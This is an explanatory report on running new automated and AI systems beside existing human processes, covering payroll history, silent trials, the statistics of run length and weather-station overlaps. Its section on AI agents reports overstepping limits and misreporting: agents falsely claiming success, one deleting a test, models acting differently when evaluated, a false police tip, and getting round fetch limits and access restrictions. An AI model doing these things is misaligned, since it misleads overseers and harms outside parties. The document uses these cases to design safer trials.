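# Running a new automated system beside the human process it will replace: parallel runs, shadow deployment and silent trials

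## What a parallel run is and what it is for

A parallel run is a period in which an organisation does the same work twice, once with its existing process and once with a new automated system, and compares the results before it relies on the new system. Companies did this with their payrolls when they bought their first computers. Hospitals now do it with artificial intelligence (AI), and some countries legally require banks to do it before they use certain models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

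Suppose a payroll office pays two thousand people a month. In March the clerks calculate everyone's pay with the software they have used for years. The same timesheets, sick notes and tax codes also go into a new system, which does its own calculation of March pay. Only the clerks' figures go to the bank. The office then reconciles the two sets of results, as Oracle's *Parallel Test Checklist* prescribes for new payroll software, and finds that they agree for all but forty people.

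This example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The clerks and their old software are the *incumbent process*, the existing way of doing the work, whether by people alone or with older software. The new system is the *candidate system*, which may or may not replace them. Each of the forty mismatches is a *discrepancy*, a case on which the two give different results. It is too early to call it an error because nobody yet knows whose error it is. *Adjudication* means deciding which result is right by an independent check, here perhaps against the employment contract and the tax tables.

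Offices easily underrate that last step. IBM (1970), in the user's guide to its 1130 computer, told customers to allow time for "deciding which system, if either, was right". The existing process also makes mistakes, sometimes many. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, cite a study in which AI models extracted quality measures from hospital records and trained staff did the same by hand. Nearly half of the discrepancies were human errors. Scoring the AI only on its agreement with the staff would have counted every discrepancy as an AI error.

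Before the run starts, the payroll office should write down its *exit criteria*, the conditions that the candidate must meet before the office switches. At the *cutover*, the office starts using the candidate's output in place of the incumbent's. *Reversibility* is the ability to return to the incumbent process after the cutover at an acceptable cost and within an acceptable time. *Dependence* means that the organisation can no longer do the work without the new system.

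The bank never received the candidate's March figures, so this parallel run is also a *shadow deployment*, in which the candidate gets live inputs and the office records its outputs without acting on them. A parallel run doesn't have to be a shadow deployment. If the clerks used the new figures to correct their own before paying, the candidate would already be influencing people's pay. In medicine, a shadow deployment is called a *silent trial*, and the clinicians do not see the outputs.

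### Other ways to change over

An organisation that wants a new system has several alternatives to running it beside the human process. They differ mainly in who is harmed if the new system is wrong and in what the organisation learns.

| Method | How the change happens | Who bears the candidate's errors | What the organisation can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate switch | The old process stops and the new one starts on a set date | Everyone, at once | How the candidate copes with the full workload, but only after the fact |
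| Phased rollout | Departments, regions or types of work switch one after another | People whose part has already switched | Faults in the early parts, in time to fix them for the later ones |
| Pilot | A limited part of the organisation uses the candidate with real effects | People whom that part serves | How staff and customers fare in real use, in a setting that may not resemble the rest |
| Canary release | Engineers send a small share of live cases to the new version and then increase it | Whoever falls into that share | Whether quality, speed and cost differ between two groups of cases |
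| Parallel run as shadow deployment | Both handle the same cases, and only the incumbent's result takes effect | Nobody, though the incumbent's own errors continue | Where the two differ on the same case, but not what would follow from acting on the candidate's answer |

An immediate switch takes the least work to organise, since nobody does the same job twice, but it can do the most harm if it goes wrong. Time magazine reported that Pennsylvania, one of the first American states to pay its employees by computer, put the machine into operation too quickly. The cheques were wildly off, and some employees had no pay just before Christmas. The state gave the job back to its clerks, which was possible because some still knew how to do it. The same article reported that a drug wholesaler in Los Angeles had to shut its newly automated warehouse for nearly two months.

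In this report, a "pilot" is a trial in which the candidate system's output counts, but only in one branch or department. IBM used the term for a more cautious arrangement, in which one or a few departments ran the old and new systems together. The word alone therefore doesn't establish whether a second set of results existed.

In a canary release, a method from software engineering, engineers send a small fraction of traffic to the new version and compare the two versions' quality, response time and cost (*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, 2026). Each case goes through only one version, so they compare two groups of cases and never see both answers to the same case. This suits a service with millions of similar requests a day. A benefits office with a few hundred unusual claims would learn little from it, and the new version's errors would affect the claimants whose cases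 it handled.

Shadow deployment removes that exposure, but it leaves people subject to the existing process's mistakes, including some the new system may have avoided. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports on a model that predicts who will become homeless within twelve months. The researchers ran it beside an existing process for handing out rental assistance. In September 2022 they listed 100 people at risk, and the existing process continued without using the list. By August 2023, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, and only 12 had received rental assistance. By the researchers' count, the model would have directed help to 17 people whom the existing process missed.

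The list also could not show whether rental assistance would have kept anyone housed, because nobody had acted on it. The researchers planned a randomised controlled trial to test that. Poursoltan and colleagues make the same distinction in health care. They write that running a model silently can establish how well it performs on local patients, but not whether patients do better once staff act on its output.

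In practice, organisations combine the methods. According to the *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026), engineers usually start with shadow deployment, then either switch directly to the new system or do a canary release first.

### Where the practice comes from

Double processing is about as old as business computing. J. Lyons & Co., a London catering firm, built its own computer, LEO, because it could not buy a suitable one. Our Computer Heritage's *LEO I delivery list* (2024) dates the first successful trial of LEO's payroll program to 1 January 1953. Caminer (2003), who managed the applications team, recalls in the memoir *Behind the Curtain at LEO* that the team checked the program with "pilot and parallel runs" and pronounced it ready that autumn.

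Lyons continued the trials until the payroll went live early in 1954, because it had no second machine and John Simmons, the chief comptroller, would not take the slightest risk with people's wages. (Our Computer Heritage gives December 1953 as the start of the regular job.) By then Simmons feared a breakdown rather than errors in the arithmetic, and he later remembered living "on tenterhooks". The machine never broke down, and by the end of 1954 about ten thousand people were on the computer payroll.

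The fear was reasonable. An experienced clerk had needed eight minutes to calculate one employee's pay, and LEO needed 1.5 seconds. At the clerk's speed, a single payroll for ten thousand employees would take more than 1,300 hours of work, and Lyons paid most of its staff weekly. A firm that had moved its payroll clerks to other work could not have calculated the pay by hand in time for payday.

American offices took similar precautions. *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960), a study of 20 offices for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found that some at first used the old and new methods together so that work would not stop if the computer failed. This required extra staff or overtime, in some cases for several months. By 1970, IBM's guide listed "parallel operation" first among three common conversion methods, followed by pilot operation and one-time cutover.

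The air traffic control term for this arrangement is *shadow mode*. A project description on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, outlines a demonstration in which upgraded control centres process all live radar and flight-plan data "without direct impact on air traffic". Live trials are a separate technique in the same project. The *Single Remote Tower Validation Strategy* from SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, specifies a passive version, in which the new system does not interfere with the working one.

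Machine-learning engineers use the same word, and the *Tutorial* traces their deployment methods to software engineering. In hospitals the preferred term is "silent trial", though McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as synonyms. The practice is spreading in hospitals. *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for running silent trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 such trials in 16 countries.

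At Lyons, the duplicate work was also the safety net, since the old process paid the staff for as long as the trials went on. In machine learning, by contrast, the incumbent is often just an earlier model. Unlike a payroll department, it can be stored and then restored by a *rollback*, a return to the previous version. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* points out that an old model may need its old data definitions and indices back as well, so engineers have to record and restore the whole configuration.

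### Four jobs for one period

People may propose a parallel run for different purposes, and a run that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

The most obvious purpose of a parallel run is to check whether the new system gets the right answers. Both processes handle the same cases, and someone works out the correct answer wherever their results differ. The organisation learns how often the new system is wrong and on what kinds of case. This works well for payroll because the correct answer exists on the day. When the system makes a prediction, as in the homelessness example, the organisation has to wait for the outcome before it can check.

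A second purpose is to test whether the system fits live data and working routines. A sound system can still fail on the data it receives. IBM warned in its guide that many supposed computer mistakes came from faulty input preparation. More recently, *The silent trial* describes a kidney model for infants that did well in development but no better than chance on live patients, partly because the image format had changed. To check the workload, a hospital can count how many alerts a model would have raised in a week and judge whether its nurses could have answered them.

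The period can also prepare staff. IBM wanted the people who prepared the input cards to practise on the new forms well before the run, and it recommended pilot operation for training. *AI Application Operations* (2026), a framework for organisations that run AI systems, lists building trust as one reason for shadow deployment. Hiding the candidate's output prevents it from influencing the human decisions it is compared with, but staff who never see the output get no practice in using or questioning it. A shadow deployment may therefore leave a manager confident in a system that staff have never used.

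Finally, a parallel run keeps the old process usable. While the clerks still calculate the pay every month, they remember the odd cases, their software gets its updates and their records stay current. Nobody has to plan for this, which is perhaps why it is seldom a stated aim. It happens because the clerks still have to get the work out, and after cutover they no longer do.

An organization can lose many of the people who ran the old process with very few layoffs, as Weinberg's offices did. Most of the offices cut back on filling vacancies while still preparing for the computer, and one hired temporary staff for posts it could not leave empty. Once the computer ran normally, the offices began to reassign the people whose jobs it had eliminated. Within a year of installation, about a third of the roughly 2,800 employees in the affected units had moved to other positions, and close to a sixth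 had quit, retired, died or gone on leave. The offices had laid off nine people. The policy was considerate, and most of the staff who remained kept their old positions, but employment in the affected units had still fallen by about 25 percent.

An organisation can therefore check the new system thoroughly, fit it to its data and train its staff, and still lose the old process. Success may even hasten the loss, because every month of matching results weakens the case for paying people to do the work a second time. Going back can also become impossible for purely technical reasons. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Final Assurance Report Audit of Payroll Validation* recorded a careful comparison of two pay databases, but "no ability to revert back" after the move.

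This matters most where the parallel period is compulsory. Banks already face such a rule for some of their models, and in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project on silent trials, says she would like them to be mandatory for medical AI. During a compulsory period, the organisation can easily go back because it still does the work the old way. It is much less clear whether it could go back at all after the cutover, or whether the rule only delays dependence on the new system until the period ends.

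## Setting up the run: whose answer counts and what the new system may touch

Much of what an organisation can learn from a parallel run depends on choices it makes before the first case arrives. It has to choose the cases, connect the new system to its data, and decide which answer takes effect, who may see the other answer, who does the extra work and what to log. A careless choice on any of these can make the new system look better or worse than it is.

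### Cases and inputs

The simplest rule is to include every case that the existing process handles during the period. Offices often leave out some cases for practical reasons, such as paper claims that nobody has scanned, and each exclusion narrows what the results cover. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, show how to report exclusions. These OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had a candidate model write the next reply. They used about 1.3 million conversations but left out business customers' traffic and any conversation with an attached file, which their software could not handle. They write that their estimates best represent this filtered set. A payroll office that leaves out people who changed jobs mid-month should say so just as plainly, because their pay is probably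 among the hardest to calculate.

The candidate should receive each case as it stood when the clerk began work on it. If the office copies its files across at the end of the day, they may already contain the clerk's corrections, or even the decision, and the candidate will look better than it is. A time-stamped copy made on arrival avoids this. The clerk may also have information the candidate lacks, for example after phoning an employer to check a figure when the candidate has only the form. The two answers may differ for that reason, so the office needs to record the information used for each.

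The separation also has to keep the candidate from affecting the existing process. Its outputs need their own store, because results written into the shared case file can change what the clerk, or the clerk's old software, reads next.

### The official answer

One answer has to count during the run, and everyone involved should know which. In a shadow deployment it is the incumbent's. A spoken rule is a weak safeguard, because a clerk who has fallen behind can copy the candidate's figure. It is safer to give the candidate no means of taking effect. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) builds this into software for upgrading a robot's skills. The system keeps separate lists of active, candidate and past versions, and the component that assigns tasks can read only the active list. In payroll, the candidate would have no access to the file that goes to the bank.

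The office also needs a rule for when the candidate's answer exposes a serious mistake in the official one, such as an error that would leave an employee with half pay. A reviewer outside the payroll team can check large discrepancies before payday and have the payment corrected once it is clear which figure is right. The comparison should still use the clerk's original figure, because otherwise the incumbent process gets credit for catching errors that the candidate found.

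### Why staff decide first

Staff should record their own decision before they see the new system's output, and preferably they should not see it at all.

Suppose that clerks working alone get 50 of 1,000 benefit claims wrong and that the candidate gets 40 wrong, never on the same claims. The office finds 90 discrepancies, and adjudication attributes 50 to the clerks and 40 to the candidate. Now suppose that the clerks see the candidate's answer first and adopt it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. Only 45 discrepancies remain, and agreement has risen from 91 to 95.5 percent, although the candidate is no better. The clerks have also copied 20 of its errors, so 20 claimants have received a wrong decision because of a system that should have had no effect on them. The office never examines these claims, because it adjudicates only discrepancies and both answers match.

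In this example the clerks' errors fall slightly, from 50 to 45, because they also adopt some of the system's correct answers. That may be a good reason to use the system as an aid, which a pilot can test. But the drop measures how well clerks work with the system, and the office wanted to know how the system compares with the clerks.

Seeing the outputs after deciding a case can also bias later decisions. A clerk who notices that the system always rejects a certain kind of receipt may start rejecting it too, or may look harder for a reason to accept it. If the office wants to train people during the run, it can show the outputs to staff who don't decide any of the cases being compared.

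Whoever evaluates the candidate needs similar discipline. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave before they looked at the figures from real use, so they could not adjust the forecasts to match. They disclose as a weakness that the forecasts incorporated a change made to the method after the model's release.

### The extra work and the log

Running two versions of a program side by side can take very little time. In the robot experiments by Qin and colleagues, all the checks before activation took about seven milliseconds per candidate in the simplest simulation and two to five seconds with simulated physics. Running a candidate beside a human process takes longer because the clerks' normal work continues and someone also has to supply the candidate's inputs, reconcile the results and adjudicate discrepancies. If each of the forty discrepancies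 in the March payroll takes half an hour to adjudicate, that work alone adds twenty hours.

Much of the extra work of a parallel run tends to fall to the clerks, because they know the rules best. If their department has to absorb the extra hours, they will rush either the comparison or the official payroll. Rushed clerks make more mistakes, which makes the existing process look worse than it normally is. The new system's project budget should therefore cover those hours.

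For each case, the log should record at least the input, both answers, the time of each answer and the version of the candidate. The version is easy to overlook when the candidate relies on another company's language model. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that the provider can release a new version that alters a product's behaviour without any change to the product's own code. If an office misses such an update, its results will combine comparisons of its clerks with two different systems.

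Zhou also lists logs among the privacy risks, since they can contain sensitive prompts and outputs and may be kept longer than the rules allow. A second set of payroll or medical results is also personal data, so someone has to decide who may read it and when to delete it.

### What live inputs add to laboratory tests

Laboratory tests avoid most of this trouble. The tester knows the right answer and can include dangerous situations that might not come up in a year of ordinary work. But a laboratory test contains only situations that somebody thought of or selected.

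Williams and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence on types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replies to an ordinary sample of real conversations predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, while replies to deliberately difficult prompts did so 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. The real conversations would also have revealed that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser as a calculator and then behaving as if it had done a search, which nobody was testing for.

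Artificial tests are easy to recognise, too. The researchers had a model sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, but only about 5 percent of the real conversations.

For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that every type of misbehaviour would stay as common as before, partly because many rates had hardly changed. It also predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator habit per 100,000 replies, when the true figure was 35.2. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real one, and much less to the choice of conversations. An office can apply this by sending the candidate its inputs through the same connections it will use after the cutover.

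These were recorded conversations, however, and recordings lack the timing of live work, in which data arrive late or out of order. Qin and colleagues tried to measure what shadow deployment adds to isolated testing of upgrades to embodied agents, AI systems that control a physical or simulated body. They used a simulated robot arm with three skills: grasping an object, aligning it with a target and placing it. For each skill, they prepared six benign upgrades and eight faulty ones. The faults included requiring wider permissions, retrying too often and losing the ability to stop safely.

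The candidates first performed standard tasks in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with added noise, delays and tool failures. In the shadow deployment that followed, the candidate and the active version received the same inputs, but only the active version moved the arm. Over five repetitions with different random settings, the sandbox accounted for 60 percent of the detected regressions (ways an upgrade was worse than the previous version) and shadow deployment for the other 40 percent.

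The two stages revealed partly different faults. Per repetition, the sandbox exposed 24 cases of drift in policy-related behaviour, 18 stalls and 6 cases of weakened recovery from failure. Shadow deployment added 17 cases of policy drift, some further stalls and 8 cases of unstable retrying, which had not appeared in the sandbox.

A payroll office cannot assume the 40 percent figure applies to its own system. The experiment took place entirely in a simulator, so even the "live" inputs were artificial. The researchers planted the faults and designed them to violate the properties that their checks measure. Shadow deployment's share also depends on the sandbox tests, since more thorough ones would have left fewer faults to find. The incumbent was an older version of the same software, so the experiment provides no evidence about comparisons with people.

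A more useful result from the same study came from recalculating the outcomes without the shadow stage. The share of activated upgrades that led to unsafe behaviour rose from 0 to 6.2 percent, while the arm's success rate barely changed, from 67.7 to 67.2 percent. Checking only whether the arm finished its tasks would therefore have shown almost no benefit from shadow deployment.

### AI agents: systems that act as they work

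The active version moved the arm, so the candidate's next input reflected a movement the candidate had not made. This is a minor problem for a grasp that lasts a few seconds but a serious one for an AI agent, a system that works towards a goal in many steps and uses software tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing records.

Suppose a clerk and an agent both handle a benefit claim with a missing payslip. The clerk phones the claimant, gets the payslip and approves the claim. The agent would have sent an email. If it sends one, the claimant gets two requests and the run is no longer a shadow deployment. If it doesn't, it has no reply to work from. The office could give it the clerk's payslip, but then the agent would benefit from a phone call it never made. The office also can't return the claimant to the starting point and run the case again.

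Even where a reset is possible, a second attempt may go differently. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compares recorded agent sessions with live repeats and with a replay that preserved the dependencies between recorded steps. The 95th percentile of input size, which only one input in twenty exceeds, differed from the recording by a factor of up to 4.98 in the live repeats and at most 1.18 in the replay. These figures measure computing load, not the quality of the work, but they suggest how far two runs of the same task can diverge.

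The office can avoid the problem by comparing single steps. It takes the case as the clerk left it at a given point and asks the agent only for the next action, much as Williams and colleagues did with chat conversations. The comparison is clean, but it doesn't show what the agent would do after its own mistake.

Read-only access allows the agent to work on a live case for longer. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a position paper on smaller companies, calls this a "read-first" agent, which can search, compare and draft but cannot write to the company's systems. Its test ends at the first step that needs something to change or someone to reply. A claim that needs only a calculation can therefore be tested in full, but the test of the claim with the missing payslip stops just where the case becomes difficult.

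Simulated responses let the test continue past that point. Williams and colleagues tried them on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A second language model wrote the reply that each tool might have given, because it was impractical to rebuild every outside system as it had been, and giving an unreleased model live access would have risked the harm they wanted to forecast.

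To measure realism, they gave another model pairs of continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, about chance, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool replies and read-only access to network services.

A simulator can write a plausible email from a claimant, but nobody knows whether the claimant would have written it. The researchers also note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path, and those are the cases an office would most want to see. Recent models also often say they suspect they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety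 evaluations than in comparable real use, so an agent may behave differently in a shadow run than after the cutover.

The run can get real replies again if the agent drafts each email or record change and a person approves, edits or discards it. Many companies already supervise their agents closely. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found that 68 percent of the agents they studied ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened.

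But the person who approves a draft sees the candidate's answer before deciding, which ruins the comparison in the way described above. An approved email also has real effects, so the office is then running a pilot. The office also doesn't learn what the agent would have done next if nobody had stopped a bad draft. A second clerk who never sees the drafts can decide the same claims on paper, which preserves part of the comparison but adds more double work. It seems sensible to begin with read-only access on live cases, use simulated replies for longer tasks, and send approved drafts only when the agent's early steps look sound.

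An agent also needs a fuller log than a payroll program does. Huo and Pan (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that tests should examine the whole *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and results, because many failures are visible only there. The agent's own summary cannot replace this record. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of them. In one session, the agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. Koch and Wellbrock add that an agent should have its own identity, with minimal permissions that the organisation can revoke. If it works under an employee's account, the log may not show whether the agent or the employee changed a record.

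### A test with outside effects

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what happened when models under test could reach real websites. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had told one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved murder that had a police tip form. It submitted a message about having seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description of the killer.

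The tip did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and that it had never reached them. But Anthropic took ten weeks to notice it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates the company's discovery of the tip in its own test logs to September 28. The police learned of the tip on October 7 and called the delay unacceptable. The evidence had been in the logs all along, so a test with live access needs someone to review its logs promptly, or at least an automatic alert for every outgoing message.

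The instructions were sensible, but they depended on someone thinking of every harmful action in advance. A technical block on all outgoing submissions would have covered the form, but technical limits can also have gaps. In other incidents in the report, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Read-only access is therefore not complete protection, because an agent may read things it has no right to see.

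Anthropic considers the known effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier. In those July cases, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. An organisation can check for this mistake by trying to send something out of the test environment before it lets the agent in.

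After the October report, Anthropic kept live internet access off for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders, but it also means the company cannot observe in those tests how a model handles the live web.

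## Deciding how long the run must last

The extra cost of a run grows every week, so somebody will soon ask when it can stop. That depends on how rare an error the office needs to rule out, how long its work cycles are, how long it takes to learn the true outcome of a case, and how often the candidate system changes during the run. Only the first of these allows a simple calculation.

### Rare errors and the rule of three

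Suppose an office has checked n cases and found no error by the candidate. The true error rate, p, may still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance is only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

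p ≈ 3/n

The *rule of three* says that if n independent cases show no error, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that limit, fewer than one in twenty runs of that length would show no error. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) gives the rule for more than 30 cases, though even at 20 cases its estimate of 15 percent is close to the exact limit of 14 percent.

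The table applies the rule to an office that handles 50 cases a day. If the run contains one error, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.75/n, and the last column shows how long the run would then have to last.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Working days with no error | Working days with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 | about 10 |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 | about 95 |
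| More than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 600 | about 950 |

Sixty working days is about three months, which many offices could manage. Six hundred is well over two years.

Eypasch wanted surgeons to use the rule because they were reporting new keyhole operations as safe after small numbers of patients. In the published series Eypasch examined, no patient lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury. The upper limit on the rate of these outcomes still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

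A plan that allows no errors can also fail a good system. A candidate that makes 1 error in 10,000 cases, a tenth of the rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, still has a 26 percent chance of making at least one error in 3,000 cases and failing. If the office plans from the start for 4,750 cases and allows one error, the candidate's chance of failing falls to about 8 percent, but the run takes 35 more working days.

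The calculation also assumes that the office would have noticed an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. In a parallel run, the office is most likely to miss errors in cases where both processes agree, because both may be wrong. If it checks 300 of these cases at random and finds them all correct, it has ruled out only a shared error rate above about 1 in 100, no matter how many cases matched.

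An upper limit on the error rate can mislead a manager who treats it as an estimate. Suppose the clerks make 1 error in 1,500 cases, and the candidate has completed 3,000 without one. The upper limit on its error rate is 1 in 1,000, so a manager who compares the two figures will conclude that the clerks are better, although the candidate has made no errors. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such limits may backfire when people use them in later decisions. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which combines the new cases with what the office already knew. If fifty similar offices have used the same software for years, ignoring their experience wastes evidence. But much of that experience will reach the office through the supplier, and the other offices may have simpler contracts. It seems fair to use prior evidence as long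 as the office writes down, before the run begins, how much weight that evidence will get.

### What breaks the calculation

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, notes that the rule holds only for independent events with a constant probability. Office work often violates both conditions.

Errors tend to come in clusters. One wrong tax table spoils every payslip that depends on it. Suppose the 50 daily cases arrive in five batches of ten, and a fault affects either a whole batch or none of it. After 60 days the office has seen 3,000 cases but only 300 batches, so even if it finds no faults, it can only rule out fault rates above 1 batch in 100. Repeated cases also provide less evidence. A payroll office that pays 2,000 people a month produces 24,000 payslips a year, but most of them repeat last month's calculation for the same person, so they provide much less evidence than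 24,000 different cases would.

The mix of cases also changes, and a low overall limit on the error rate can hide a high one for an unusual group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If only 60 of the 3,000 clean cases concern people who changed jobs mid-month, the limit for those people is 3 in 60, or 5 percent. The office can report a limit for each important type of case and continue the run for types that still have too little evidence.

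Updates to the candidate are a harder problem because, strictly speaking, the count starts again with each new version. If the supplier changes the system every month, each version handles only about 1,050 cases, and the office can at best rule out error rates above about 1 in 350. It can ask the supplier to freeze the version for the length of the run, or it can put the logged inputs through each new version, which for a payroll calculation takes hours instead of months. The old cases are weaker evidence, however, if the supplier used them to find and repair faults, because the new version will naturally do well on them.

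#### Stopping when the figures look good

Managers under pressure may also stop the run at a lucky moment. Suppose a candidate averages exactly 1 error per 1,000 cases. Its chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error is 5 percent, which is the risk the rule was designed to allow. But if the office restarts the count after every error and switches after 3,000 clean cases in a row, the same candidate, with no improvement, has about a 44 percent chance of passing within 240 working days.

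Restarting the run is reasonable when the supplier has actually repaired something, but each restart gives the new system another chance to pass by luck. The office should therefore set the number of cases in advance, limit the number of restarts and record every failed attempt alongside the successful one.

Stopping early because of bad results is different, since it cannot let a poor candidate through. Clinical researchers often write a rule for this before a trial. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the protocol for a trial of a vein-widening procedure for multiple sclerosis, sets the highest acceptable rate of serious adverse events at 4 percent. Its table lists the number of events at which the investigators must consider whether to continue, such as two among 13 to 27 patients or ten among 158 to 177. At each of these points, the probability that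 the true rate exceeds 4 percent is at least 90 percent.

An office can draw up the same kind of table for its candidate system. A bad candidate harms nobody in a shadow deployment, so the table mainly saves the clerks months of duplicate work on a system that will fail.

### Seasons: what weather services learned

Counting cases is not enough when the work changes over the year. Weather services have unusually good evidence on this because they have spent decades replacing human observers and glass thermometers with automatic stations, often running the old and new methods together at the same site.

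An international treaty has banned the manufacture and trade of mercury instruments, so many weather services have little choice about switching thermometers, and their reason for the overlap differs a little from a payroll office's. Climatologists use the overlap to work out how much to correct the readings. Without a correction, a new thermometer that reads half a degree lower than the old one would make the climate record show a cooling that never happened.

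In 2018 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, suggested in *Measurements at Automatic Weather Stations* that parallel measurements last 12 months for wind, 24 for temperature, humidity, sunshine and evaporation, and 60 for precipitation. It calls 24 months, or two seasonal cycles, a useful compromise. The overlap can be shorter in the tropics and on islands. A footnote cites earlier WMO guidance that one year of parallel measurements "does not suffice". One year includes each month only once, so an unusual January looks just like a normal January difference between the instruments.

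A short run can miss differences that change with the seasons. *Replacing mechanical thermometers with electronic thermometers in a Mediterranean test station* (Delitala, 2014) compared readings from 1996 to 2007 in one field in Sardinia, where a mechanical instrument from 1959 stood a few dozen metres from an electronic one. Over about 3,100 days, their daily maximum temperatures differed by only 0.06 °C on average. But the mechanical thermometer's maximum was about 1 °C higher in December and about 0.8 °C lower in June. A trial in winter alone would have led to the wrong correction for summer, and the average for the whole year hides the problem. So the run has to cover the full cycle, and somebody has to look at the months separately.

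The mechanical thermometer's daily minimum was about 0.75 °C higher in every season, so a single month would probably have revealed the difference. This difference matters more for the climate record because it doesn't cancel out over the year. According to Delitala, the switch made minimum temperatures look too low, so real warming at similar sites may have been greater than the records show.

The German weather service ran its comparison at many more sites. *Climate reference stations in Germany* (Kaspar, Hannak and Schreiber, 2016) describes a group of stations where observers kept taking readings three times a day beside the automatic instruments. The service planned ten years of parallel readings at five of the stations, and two to five years for each later generation of automatic sensors. Averaged over all the stations, the automatic readings were only 0.02 °C lower than the observers'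 readings. Maximum temperatures again showed a seasonal difference, larger in summer, which depended on the shelter around the thermometer.

Even this careful comparison changed partway through. In October 2014, the service replaced the shelter of the automatic thermometer at Frankfurt airport, so the results there come from two set-ups. Germany had also changed how it calculates the daily mean, from a formula based on three readings to the average of 24 hourly ones. The new instruments alone moved the mean by 0.03 °C, and both changes together moved it by 0.08 °C, so the new calculation had the larger effect. An office that introduces new software and new working rules on the same day will have the same difficulty separating their effects.

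Even a year-long run can miss rare conditions. The University of Reading's *Temperature measurement tech still effective 160 years on* reports on a comparison of more than 1.5 million readings from a traditional shelter and a fan-ventilated thermometer. The differences were usually minimal but exceeded 1 °C in some rare weather. For an office, the equivalent might be a change in the law or a sudden rise in claims after a factory closes. The office can't schedule such events, but it can test the candidate system on records from the last time one happened.

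The German weather service could continue its parallel run for ten years because it employed observers at only a few reference stations and automated the rest of the network. A benefits agency could similarly keep running both processes in one branch after the others have switched. But a weather service can correct old temperatures once it knows the bias, whereas a family whose claim the system wrongly refuses may lose its home before anyone finds the error. A long run in one branch is therefore better suited to catching seasonal problems after the agency has ruled out the common errors.

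### Year-end in payroll and slow outcomes in lending

At the end of the tax year, a payroll office issues annual statements, resets running totals and loads new tax rates. Bonuses and unused holiday often fall due around the same time. The office with 2,000 employees could run its new system from March to August, reconcile 12,000 payslips and still not test most of this work. Either the run has to include a year-end or the office has to process last year's closing months separately on the new system. The second option is much faster, but it tests last year's rules and data, so it makes sense to have the old software calculate the first real year-end as well.

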